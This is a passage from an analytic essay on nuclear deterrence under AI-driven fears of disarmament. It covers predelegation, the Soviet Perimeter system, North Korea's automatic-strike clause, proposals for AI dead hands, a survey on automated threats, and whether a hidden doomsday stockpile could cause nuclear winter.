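A country about to lose its weapons may not have good reason to fire them first, despite the common saying "use them or lose them". In the earlier examples, the country that fears for its arsenal is usually the weaker one and has almost no chance of disarming its rival, so the first row of the table applies to it. Even if it is certain that an attack is coming, it loses 1,001 by firing first and 1,000 by waiting.

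Waiting might be much better than that. If the stronger country used very accurate, low-yield weapons, the weaker one might lose its arsenal but relatively few people. If that loss counted as 300, starting a full nuclear war to avoid it would be absurd, even if the attack were certain, because the war would also destroy the weaker country's cities.

"Use it or lose it" makes more sense in two situations. In one, the leaders think that being disarmed is as bad as nuclear war, perhaps because they expect to die either way. According to The New Republic, the American and Israeli bombing campaign Operation Epic Fury killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its security cabinet. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the rulers of a small nuclear power might conclude that they would be killed if they lost their arsenal. They would then have little reason to hold back, and a wish for revenge or a faint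 hope of success could be enough to make them launch.

In the other, firing first would reduce the damage, as in the earlier example of a leader who would lose fewer cities by going first. A country like Russia, with over a thousand deployed warheads, might reason this way even if it could not disarm its rival. This reasoning is much less plausible for North Korea, whose missiles could do little to reduce an American attack.

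A weaker country therefore has better reasons to adopt a policy of launching on warning than to strike first. The policy might deter an attack, so that the country never has to fire, whereas a first strike makes war certain. But in a crisis, the two may differ by only a few minutes and one ambiguous warning signal.

### When a rival only seems able to disarm

Geist and Lohn argue that an AI system for finding nuclear weapons can be dangerous even if it doesn't work, as long as the other side thinks it might. They suggest that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. Their paper draws on three workshops that RAND held in 2017, where specialists in nuclear security and AI considered what might happen by 2040. Some participants feared that a country at risk of losing its ability to retaliate would come under pressure to attack first or enlarge its arsenal.

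Mobile missiles are the main example. In a RAND model, an attacker needs three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight to be confident of destroying one launcher, but only one or two cruise missiles if it fires from close by. An attacker would therefore want its weapons near the launchers, where the defender would probably notice them. Even then, the attacker might have only minutes in which to strike, so both sides would feel they had to act quickly. The stronger country might not intend to attack at all, and could simply benefit from the concessions its rival made out of fear.

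Others have since made the same point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that the "mere impression" of such a capability could push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert and make them take ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified fears might make states quick to fire in a crisis. These papers add little evidence, since they share two authors and the earlier one cites Geist and Lohn.

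Some of the workshop participants disagreed. One group, whom Geist and Lohn call "Complacents", thought that finding every weapon among the decoys would remain too hard even for advanced AI. Geist himself later argued that the task may be computationally intractable. This gives governments a reason to be less afraid, but the argument about perception still stands because they can fear things that are impossible. Another group, the "Subversionists", pointed out that small changes to an image can make AI misidentify it completely. A country confident of fooling its rival's AI could relax, but it would have to rely on a trick that it could not test on the real system.

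The historical evidence supports part of the argument. Russia went back to silos after it began to worry about its mobile missiles, and fear of a disarming strike may be one reason for China's new silos and warning system. These fears have so far led governments to build more and prepare to fire sooner, but neither country has launched a nuclear attack because of them. The danger that a state would strike first remains a prediction about a crisis that has not happened.

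Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree not to station weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of each other's mobile launchers. That would give both sides more time to check an alarm. Compliance would be fairly easy to verify for missiles on land but very hard for cruise missiles on submarines. The agreement would not reduce the threat from a rival that seemed able to break into the launch network from any distance.

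## Delegating or automating the order to retaliate

A rival with much better AI might prevent a nuclear power from retaliating by killing its leader or breaking the links that carry the launch order. To guard against this, the government can decide in advance who or what may launch in the leader's place. It can give the authority to military commanders, which strategists call predelegation. Or it can build a dead hand, a system that launches, or releases authority to launch, when its sensors indicate that the leadership is gone.

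Delegating or automating the order to retaliate is quicker and cheaper than building submarines, but it protects only the order, which is useless if an attacker has already sunk the submarines and destroyed the silos. These measures therefore do little for a government worried that new sensors will reveal its submarines, but much more for one worried about assassination or a cyberattack.

### Always and never

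The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to fire when it gives the order, and never to fire otherwise. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgement that no organisation can fully meet both demands. For example, a lock that needs a code from the president makes theft and mutiny harder, but it also leaves the weapon unusable if the president dies before sending the code.

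Suppose an attack has an even chance of killing or isolating any one person who can order a launch. If only the president can do so, retaliation fails half the time. If six people can, the chance of losing all of them is under 2 per cent (0.5^6). But suppose each person also has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching wrongly, through error, deception or madness. Over thirty years, the chance of a wrongful launch is about 3 per cent with one person and 16 per cent with six.

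A government can reduce this risk by requiring any two of the six to agree. At least two would survive the attack 89 per cent of the time, and one deranged officer could no longer start a war alone. However, the two survivors would need a working link to each other, and a false report that fooled one might well fool the other. (All these sums assume that the six succeed or fail independently.)

### Eisenhower's instructions

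In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower delegated to commanders the authority to use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. On 22 May 1957 he extended this to wider emergencies, such as a nuclear attack on the United States when nobody could reach him, and in late 1959 he approved detailed instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows how closely he supervised the drafting. Eisenhower did not want anyone to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he insisted that only six or seven top commanders should read the instructions, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

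Commanders held this authority only until they could reach the president or his successor, but a wide range of events could trigger it. Overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany and there had been no time to consult Washington, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

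Some safeguards relied on the technology of the time. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains instructions to one commander, which refer to a set procedure for authenticating a nuclear attack on the United States. They also tell him to warn his aircrews that they might be recalled before they reach their targets, which is impossible with ballistic missiles.

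Eisenhower worried that his top commanders would pass the authority further down. In a discussion that the National Security Archive has published, he objected to their passing it to anyone without his specific approval, even to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for RAND around 1960, later wrote that this had already happened in the Pacific. Radio contact between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of most days, so Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in Hawaii, had authorised his subordinates to act if they lost contact with him.

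Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept Eisenhower's instructions in force. Historians began to write about predelegation in the early 1980s, but documentary proof came only with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported at the time that some elements of the policy still existed, according to unnamed sources. Such secrecy can weaken deterrence, because an enemy who doesn't know that the generals can retaliate may still think it worthwhile to kill the president.

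### What people still did in the Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which reportedly entered service in 1985. Former Soviet officers disagree about the details, but Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, somebody switches the system on.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
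3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff in Moscow.
4. If no order to stop arrives within a set time, which accounts put at between fifteen minutes and an hour, authority to launch passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers fire rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

People therefore had to act at the beginning and the end. Some former officials say the Soviet Union never put the system into operation, while others say it was active but are vague about how much of it was automatic. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered but rejected a fully automatic version.

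Perimeter required a nuclear explosion to activate, so the false satellite alarm of 1983 could not have set it off. Former officers told researchers that its purpose was to calm the Soviet leadership. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. This would also explain why the Soviet government never told the Americans about the system, since it could reassure Soviet leaders even if their enemies did not know it existed.

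The duty officers may have been a weaker safeguard than they appear. They would have known that a nuclear weapon had gone off and that Moscow was silent, and probably little else. An officer who saw only the machine's reports would have little basis for refusing, unlike Petrov, who had another source of information when he questioned the machine in 1983.

The United States automated the transmission of launch orders but left the decision to people. From 1968, Strategic Air Command had a network that could keep sending a launch order once a person had issued it, even if the enemy then destroyed the command centres.

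### Britain's letters of last resort

British prime ministers leave instructions on whether to retaliate in case they are killed in an attack. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each missile submarine. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. One of the commander's checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The letter can reportedly order the commander to retaliate, to hold fire, to use his own judgement or to place the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. The historian Peter Hennessy explored the practice in *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio programme.

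This arrangement involves much less time pressure than Perimeter because a hidden submarine can wait. Its commander can spend days listening for signs of a surviving government, whereas the officers in the Soviet bunker had to act before the next warheads arrived. But if AI exposed the submarine, the commander might have to decide within minutes.

### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea's September 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but it also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The clause dates from that law, although Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* presented it as new in 2026.

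*North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification* (Kim, Park and Reddy, 2026) describes a document that appears to be the constitution the country's parliament approved in March 2026. It seems to let Kim Jong Un delegate command of the nuclear forces to another official. According to Babel's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, this official is the head of the nuclear command, whom Kim appoints and who could himself decide whether to retaliate.

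Babel attributes the change to the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) points instead to the danger of a South Korean or American strike on Kim. South Korea has long planned precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leaders. Both explanations may be right, since the events of 2026 would have made an old danger seem more urgent. The Institute also notes that North Korea had never before mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command.

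"Automatically" could mean either that a machine launches the missiles or that officers have standing orders to fire without asking Kim. In both cases, the published threshold is much lower than Perimeter's. The Soviet system required a nuclear explosion and loss of contact with the General Staff, whereas the North Korean clause requires only that an attack put the command system in danger. A conventional missile that hit a communications bunker might be enough, even if Kim was unharmed and the attacker wanted only a limited war.

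### An American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, suggested that the United States might need a dead hand of its own, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They have since repeated their case, which *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises. They argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave the president less and less time to respond. A first strike might disable NC3 before he could give an order, and an enemy who expected this might be tempted to attack.

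The proposal addresses a real weakness, but speed is a poor reason for it. American submarines can fire long after the first warheads land, but after an attack on Washington the country would lack a lawful order to fire and a way to send it. The United States could fix much of this by protecting the president's successors and adding communication links. Horowitz and colleagues suggest uncrewed aircraft that stay aloft for long periods and relay messages if the satellites fail. Predelegation would also work, and it would leave the decision to a person who could ask questions.

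A fast system would also lack Perimeter's best safeguard, which is that it waits for an explosion before acting. To save missiles that an enemy could destroy within ten minutes, a fast system would have to act on a warning. The same false alarms that make launching on warning dangerous could then trigger it, with nobody to overrule it.

Even people who want more AI in nuclear forces mostly oppose letting it order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could improve early warning but insist that accountable humans must make the moral decision to use nuclear weapons.

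### A survey about an automated threat

A government could also use an automated launch system to coerce its neighbours. Nuclear threats in support of an invasion are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. Strategists compare these standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat would have a similar effect.

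A survey experiment asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Putin warned NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but didn't mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Half the surveys said that Putin would still decide whether to launch, and the other half said that an AI system would launch automatically. Both groups learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. After each version, respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO carried out such attacks, and said whether Britain should help with them.

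The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the public. Making the nuclear threat explicit had a large effect, whether Putin or a computer would decide to carry it out. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. When a computer rather than Putin would decide, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was also higher, at 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

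Those respondents had read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In February 2024 the researchers repeated the survey with about 1,060 people and left that statement out. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 British MPs answered a shorter survey with the milder wording. Each MP read both versions of the nuclear threat, in random order. The table gives their average answers.

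| | No explicit nuclear threat | Putin would decide | AI would launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely changed how likely the MPs thought nuclear use was, and its effect on their fear of an accident was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when AI would launch, a net change of about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have thought they could more easily justify to voters a decision to back down. The survey tested neither explanation. Schwartz and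 Horowitz wrote in their 2026 article that automation made the threats more credible, which fits the results for the public much better than those for the MPs.

The surveys are good evidence that the wording changed the answers, because the researchers randomised what people read or the order in which they read it. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis, when a prime minister would have military advice, allies to consult and far more to lose than a survey respondent. The scenario also had Western intelligence confirm that the system was on, which spared the threatening state the difficult problem of proving it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation exists in software, which is hard to show to an enemy. A leader who automated his threat but could not prove it would have given up control without convincing the enemy that he had.

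The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a dead hand would deter a disarming strike, since the imagined threat was made in support of an invasion. It does suggest that governments could be tempted to automate for reasons other than fear. But this might backfire later, because explicit nuclear threats raised public support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament.

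### Would a frightened government hand over the decision?

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states to take more risks with automation when they are less confident in their second strike. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster system that could fail in new ways, but one that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of an attack might accept that risk. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to automate.

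The great powers' behaviour gives this some support. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers and submarines. The United States, which has more reason to trust its submarines, decided to keep people aboard its new B-21 bomber. In 2016, the general in charge of its bombers and silo missiles said he liked having a "man in the loop" for nuclear missions. Horowitz and colleagues also cite Lora Saalman's finding that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while the reverse is true of American officials. But other differences between these countries could explain the same choices. Russia, for instance, relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker.

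Horowitz also gives reasons why his prediction might be wrong. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, and they find it very hard to verify that an AI system will behave properly in a situation nobody has tested. Leaders also dislike limiting their own choices. The precedents mostly support this view. The Soviet Union kept officers in the bunker, and North Korea's new provision appears to name an official rather than a machine. There is no public evidence that any government has given a computer the whole decision to retaliate.

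Dictators may find it especially difficult to choose between delegating and automating. An officer who can launch nuclear weapons without permission is a potential rival, and one who secretly opposes the regime may refuse to fire. Horowitz thinks dictators could therefore come to prefer algorithms, which would leave fewer people between them and the weapons. However, a dictator who wants to control everything may be just as reluctant to let a machine act without him.

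Both fear of AI and confidence in it could influence the decision to automate retaliation. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. He thinks the danger is greatest during the early enthusiasm. His article deals with AI built for particular tasks rather than AGI, but the pattern suggests that just after a rival's sudden advance could be a bad time to make decisions about launch authority, because a government might be both terrified of AI and too impressed by it.

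A country that is behind in AI has a further reason to be cautious about giving an AI the launch decision, because its rival could use a more capable AI to deceive that system. Pressure sensors, a timer and two officers might be harder to fool than an elaborate AI system.

### False triggers, forged messages and officers cut off from home

Automated systems often fail in conditions their designers did not consider. In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line. A dead hand would have to work the first time in conditions that have never existed. Engineers could train an AI version only on simulated attacks, because there are no records of a large nuclear war. Even a simple version could mistake an accident with one of the country's own warheads for an attack if a crisis had already cut the system's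 link to the leadership.

The inputs can be misleading even when the machine works as designed. In the early 1980s the KGB used a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power and warn when the Soviet Union might need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to report information that matched their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war. The program's results then strengthened that belief and may have contributed to Soviet alarm during a NATO exercise in 1983.

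Keeping a person in charge does not always prevent mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted the system's output.

An enemy could also trick a dead hand into not retaliating. Perimeter stopped if it could still reach the General Staff, so an attacker that had killed everyone there might forge a signal that they were still alive. Voices and codes that would convince a human commander are harder to forge, but an AGI might manage it. A third country that wanted two rivals to destroy each other might instead try to trigger a dead hand by imitating an attack. A government that uses a dead hand to protect itself against assassination could therefore become more exposed to hackers.

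Cyber weaknesses may also tempt an opponent to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which players could exploit a flaw in their opponent's NC3. Many did, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

Human commanders are much harder to hack than software, but they can panic or disobey. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Moscow had not predelegated the decision to fire it, but the crew had lost contact with Moscow and could not find out what was happening. According to a crew member's later account, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, until another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped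 to calm him. Historians dispute how close he came to firing it.

Delegation also makes a war harder to stop. A commander who gains authority to fire because he has lost communications cannot hear about a ceasefire. If an attack kills the leadership, there may be nobody left who can negotiate one. A dead hand may retaliate when the survivors would rather it did not, for instance after an attack that spared most of their cities.

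Suppose a country faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack on its leadership, and a dead hand would halve that chance. The dead hand would prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average, so if a false launch is as bad as an attack, the system is worth having only if false launches happen less than once every 2,000 years. No government could establish this by testing. Even a system with a 2 per cent chance of a false launch each year would have about a 45 per cent chance of running for forty years without one (0.98^40).

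### Promises to keep humans in control

Four nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2022. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans rather than AI should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz's list of states with such commitments does not include Russia, North Korea or Pakistan.

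The promises differ in scope. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. That seems to cover early warning as well as launch. The statement by Biden and Xi concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would apparently still allow an AI system to warn the president of incoming missiles.

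These promises would rule out a machine that made the whole decision to launch, but none clearly forbids predelegation, even to dozens of officers. A general with advance authority to launch is a human in control, and so is the official in North Korea's new constitution. Even Perimeter might have complied, since officers in the bunker had to fire the rockets.

They would also be very hard to verify. Satellites can count silos but cannot show whether the officer inside a bunker still has to approve a launch. A government could remove that step with a software update, or keep the officer but give him ten seconds to object. Horowitz acknowledges that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. He suggests governments could still share information about autonomous systems and notify each other of accidents, as the American and Soviet navies did under a 1972 agreement on incidents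 at sea.

Horowitz also expects the states that are least sure of their second strike to be the least willing to promise human control. Whether other states discovered a broken promise would depend on why the government had broken it. A government that automated its weapons to coerce others would have to advertise the system for the threat to work. A government that automated its weapons out of fear might keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

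## Threatening destruction on a global scale

Most ways of saving a deterrent still require a weapon to reach the enemy, but Goldstein and Salib describe one that doesn't. A weaker state could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place, presumably on its own soil, and threaten to detonate it there rather than let a rival destroy the country. Enough explosions might cause nuclear winter, a sudden cooling of the whole planet, which would harm the rival too. The rival's interceptors couldn't prevent this, because the weapons wouldn't be launched on missiles.

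Goldstein and Salib don't recommend this. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous.

### A timer that somebody must keep resetting

Goldstein and Salib expect states to use dead hands, which might launch unless someone cancelled the launch cryptographically at regular intervals. They don't say that the hidden stockpile would work this way, but it could. An official with a secret digital key would sign a cancellation message, say once a day. A computer beside the bombs would check the signature and reset its timer. If no valid message arrived in time, it would detonate the bombs. Killing the leadership or cutting the cables would therefore set them off, and an attacker could prevent this only by stealing the key or breaking the system.

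Perimeter needed a nuclear explosion to trigger it, whereas this system would detonate its bombs if nobody cancelled the timer, which could happen because of a coup, a power cut or a software fault. Suppose that each cancellation has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure in thirty years is then about 1 per cent with one cancellation a day, and about 23 per cent with one an hour. A longer interval between cancellations reduces this risk, but it gives an attacker more time to find and dismantle the bombs before the timer runs out.

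### Herman Kahn's doomsday machine

The idea of a bomb that needs no delivery is as old as nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2012), in *In Search of a Bigger Boom*, writes that during the Second World War the physicist Edward Teller kept a list of imaginary bombs on his blackboard at Los Alamos. He listed the delivery method for the largest as "Backyard", because it would probably kill everyone on Earth wherever it went off. Teller later proposed building a 10,000-megaton bomb, Sundial, with a 1,000-megaton bomb called Gnomon to set it off. According to an article republished by History News Network, his proposal shocked other scientists, but the Livermore weapons laboratory worked on Gnomon for several years.

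Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described the best-known version of this threat in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. Air Force Magazine reprinted an extract as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn's imaginary device cost $10 billion and lay thousands of feet underground, where a computer connected it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the device would destroy all human life.

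Kahn also imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", which would enforce a published list of things the Soviet Union must not do. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. The two lists would conflict immediately, because each would probably begin by forbidding the other side from building a doomsday machine.

Herman Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable, according to a collection of extracts from his work (Wohlstetter, 2010). A doomsday machine does well on most of these but cannot be controlled. Kahn wrote that it gives deterrence the best possible chance of working, but that any failure kills too many people too automatically. He also objected to giving people the switch, because he thought no Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over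 the world. He thought many people would see building the machine as the worst provocation short of an attack, and he expected most leaders to prefer surrender, or a large risk of surprise attack, to building one.

Kahn expected neither superpower to build a doomsday machine, mainly because both were fairly content with the world as it was. He was less sure about future powers that might be "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". A government that expects a rival's AI to disarm it fits that description much better than the Soviet government of 1960 did. Such a government might build the machine even though Kahn's reasons for thinking it a bad idea still apply.

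### From burning cities to failed harvests

Kahn simply assumed that his device would work. Whether Goldstein and Salib's threat would work depends on a chain of physical effects, which the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out:

1. The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast damages buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm with a powerful column of rising air.
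2. The column carries soot upwards. Rain and settling soon remove soot from the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can remain for years.
3. The soot blocks sunlight, so the land cools and rainfall changes. Ozone loss also lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground.
4. Crops and livestock produce less food, and fisheries may suffer too, so people far from the war may starve.

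Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted that nuclear war would severely affect the climate. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports their finding that a war between the United States and Russia, even with today's smaller arsenals, could make the Earth as cold as it was in the coldest part of the last Ice Age. The cooling would begin within weeks and be greatest after two or three years, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026).

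The number of deaths depends heavily on what the survivors do. Jehn cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who argued that famine could kill more people than the explosions, assuming that international food trade would stop and farmers would adapt very little. In 2024, Rivers and colleagues assumed that trade would continue and countries would quickly adopt new food sources, and concluded that many or even all of the famine deaths might be preventable. Neither set of assumptions is safe, since even a smaller nuclear war would severely disrupt trade.

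The main sceptics work at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos found much milder effects than the university scientists had. Jehn objects that outsiders cannot easily obtain the Los Alamos data and code to check the result. He also reports criticism that the university scientists make overly pessimistic assumptions, and says that many of their studies rely on the same modelling data. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have shaped the debate, because nuclear winter would make a first strike harder to justify. That is a reason to check both sides' assumptions, though it doesn't show who is right.

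Both sides of the nuclear winter debate largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there, which depends on how well modern cities burn. Jehn says estimates range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

The National Academies report, which Congress commissioned, did not settle the dispute. Its committee ran no models of its own and found large uncertainties at every step. The committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed far more warheads than now exist. It therefore proposed that different research groups model the same scenarios, ranging from one warhead to 2,000. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

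### Would bombs at a remote site make enough smoke?

The alarming estimates are for wars in which cities burn, and a remote site has much less fuel. In *Smoke production from multiple nuclear explosions in nonurban areas*, Small and Bush (1985) estimated how much smoke wildfires would produce if a large nuclear war hit rural military sites, given the vegetation and weather at each. Even in the worst season, the smoke was about a tenth of what they thought necessary to dim the sun seriously. Because that estimate covered attacks on a great many sites, one hidden stockpile would probably produce far less smoke.

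If a state spread 100 one-megaton warheads through dry forest and each burned everything within 10 kilometres, together they would burn about 31,000 square kilometres. Canada's 2023 wildfires burned roughly 150,000 square kilometres without causing anything like a nuclear winter. The comparison is imperfect, because fires that all start at once might carry smoke higher. But Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 rising far into the stratosphere. That smoke did not noticeably cool the planet either.

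Hiding the bombs in a deep tunnel would protect them from discovery and attack, but the surrounding rock would absorb the heat meant to start the fires. Bombs stored together would also burn much of the same ground. Forests burn poorly under snow or after heavy rain, so the threat would be weaker for part of every year.

Explosions at ground level could also cool the planet by throwing up dust. *Dust*, a chapter of a 1985 report by the US National Research Council, gives a likely figure of 0.3 million tonnes of dust per megaton, about 8 per cent of it fine enough to affect the climate. The 100 warheads would therefore produce 2.4 million tonnes of fine dust. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by only about half a degree. Lifting much dust that high takes a yield of roughly a megaton, and most modern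 warheads are smaller.

A state could instead build enormous bombs for the purpose. In the early 1960s, Time reported that the physicist W. H. Clark thought smaller nations could afford bombs close to doomsday size. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein 2021) describes the largest bomb ever exploded, which had a yield of about 50 megatons and went off over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya in 1961. The explosion caused no noticeable cooling. But above about 150 megatons, according to the calculations in *Dust*, the fireball might carry great quantities of dust hundreds of kilometres up. Nobody has tested this. A state that relied on it would need a new weapons programme, which would take time and might attract attention.

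Burning cities would be the most reliable way to produce soot, but a state that can't deliver a bomb by missile or smuggle one abroad can burn only its own. Threatening to burn its own cities is therefore the version of the threat most likely to harm the climate, and also the most suicidal.

A threat might still deter the rival if the rival could not rule it out. But a state with much better AI might have better climate models, and the weaker state could not prove those models wrong without carrying out the threat.

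In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a large first strike would damage the climate so badly that it would put the attacker's own survival at risk, even without retaliation. Later scientists called this "self-assured destruction". If Sagan was right, a victim whose cities would burn already has some of the protection that the hidden stockpile is meant to provide. But an attacker using small, accurate warheads against rural silos would burn much less and, given the evidence on rural fires, might escape the effect altogether.

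### Making an irrational threat believable

Even if the stockpile would work, a rival could doubt that the state would use it. If the rival seized a border province, detonating the bombs would not recover the province and would starve the state's own people. Even after a disarming strike, the survivors would usually be better off without a nuclear winter. The leaders might threaten to detonate the bombs but decide not to when the time came.

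*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) uses two people in a rowing boat to illustrate how hard it is to make such a threat believable. If one says he will tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat may now tip over even if neither of them wants it to. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The outcome has to be partly out of the threatener's control, because if he only says "I may do it", his opponent will guess that, given a free choice, he would choose to live.

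His purest example is a box containing a roulette wheel. The box's owner tells an enemy that the wheel will spin once a day, with a known chance of starting total war, until the enemy meets his demands, and shows that he cannot stop it sooner. If the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 3 per cent after a month and 31 per cent after a year, so the enemy can avoid most of the danger by giving in quickly. A much larger daily chance would defeat the purpose, because war might start before the enemy had time to comply.

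A weaker state could connect such a box to its stockpile if a rival invaded or began making demands. The box would help much less against a disarming strike, which might be over in minutes, before the wheel had spun many times. To guard against such a strike, the state would have to leave the wheel spinning in peacetime. The danger would then build year after year, even if the rival had done nothing and had no way to end it.

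The state could instead program the system to use a single random draw to decide whether to detonate when its sensors report an attack. Suppose the sensors have a 1 per cent chance of giving a false report each year. A system that always detonates would have about a 26 per cent chance of detonating by mistake within thirty years. If it detonated only one time in ten, that chance would fall to about 3 per cent, but a real attacker would also face only a 10 per cent risk of setting it off. Kahn thought a small risk of utter destruction might deter a nation better than the certainty of lesser damage. But a rival bold enough to try an untested disarming strike might accept this risk too.

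Leaving the decision to a human avoids some of these mechanical failures but brings back the doubt about whether anyone would carry out the threat. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in *International Security*, questions Schelling's solution partly for this reason. In many nuclear crises, someone can still choose whether to escalate. Fear or anger may then make the outcome uncertain, but not in the controlled way that Schelling's roulette wheel does. A leader known for his temper may make the threat more believable, but only because he is more likely to carry it out.

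Even if automation or chance made the threat believable, most people might still reject the risk. According to Wohlstetter's collection, Kahn asked people to choose between an invulnerable nuclear force with a 1 per cent risk of accidental war and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most preferred the vulnerable one.

### Countries that have no part in the quarrel

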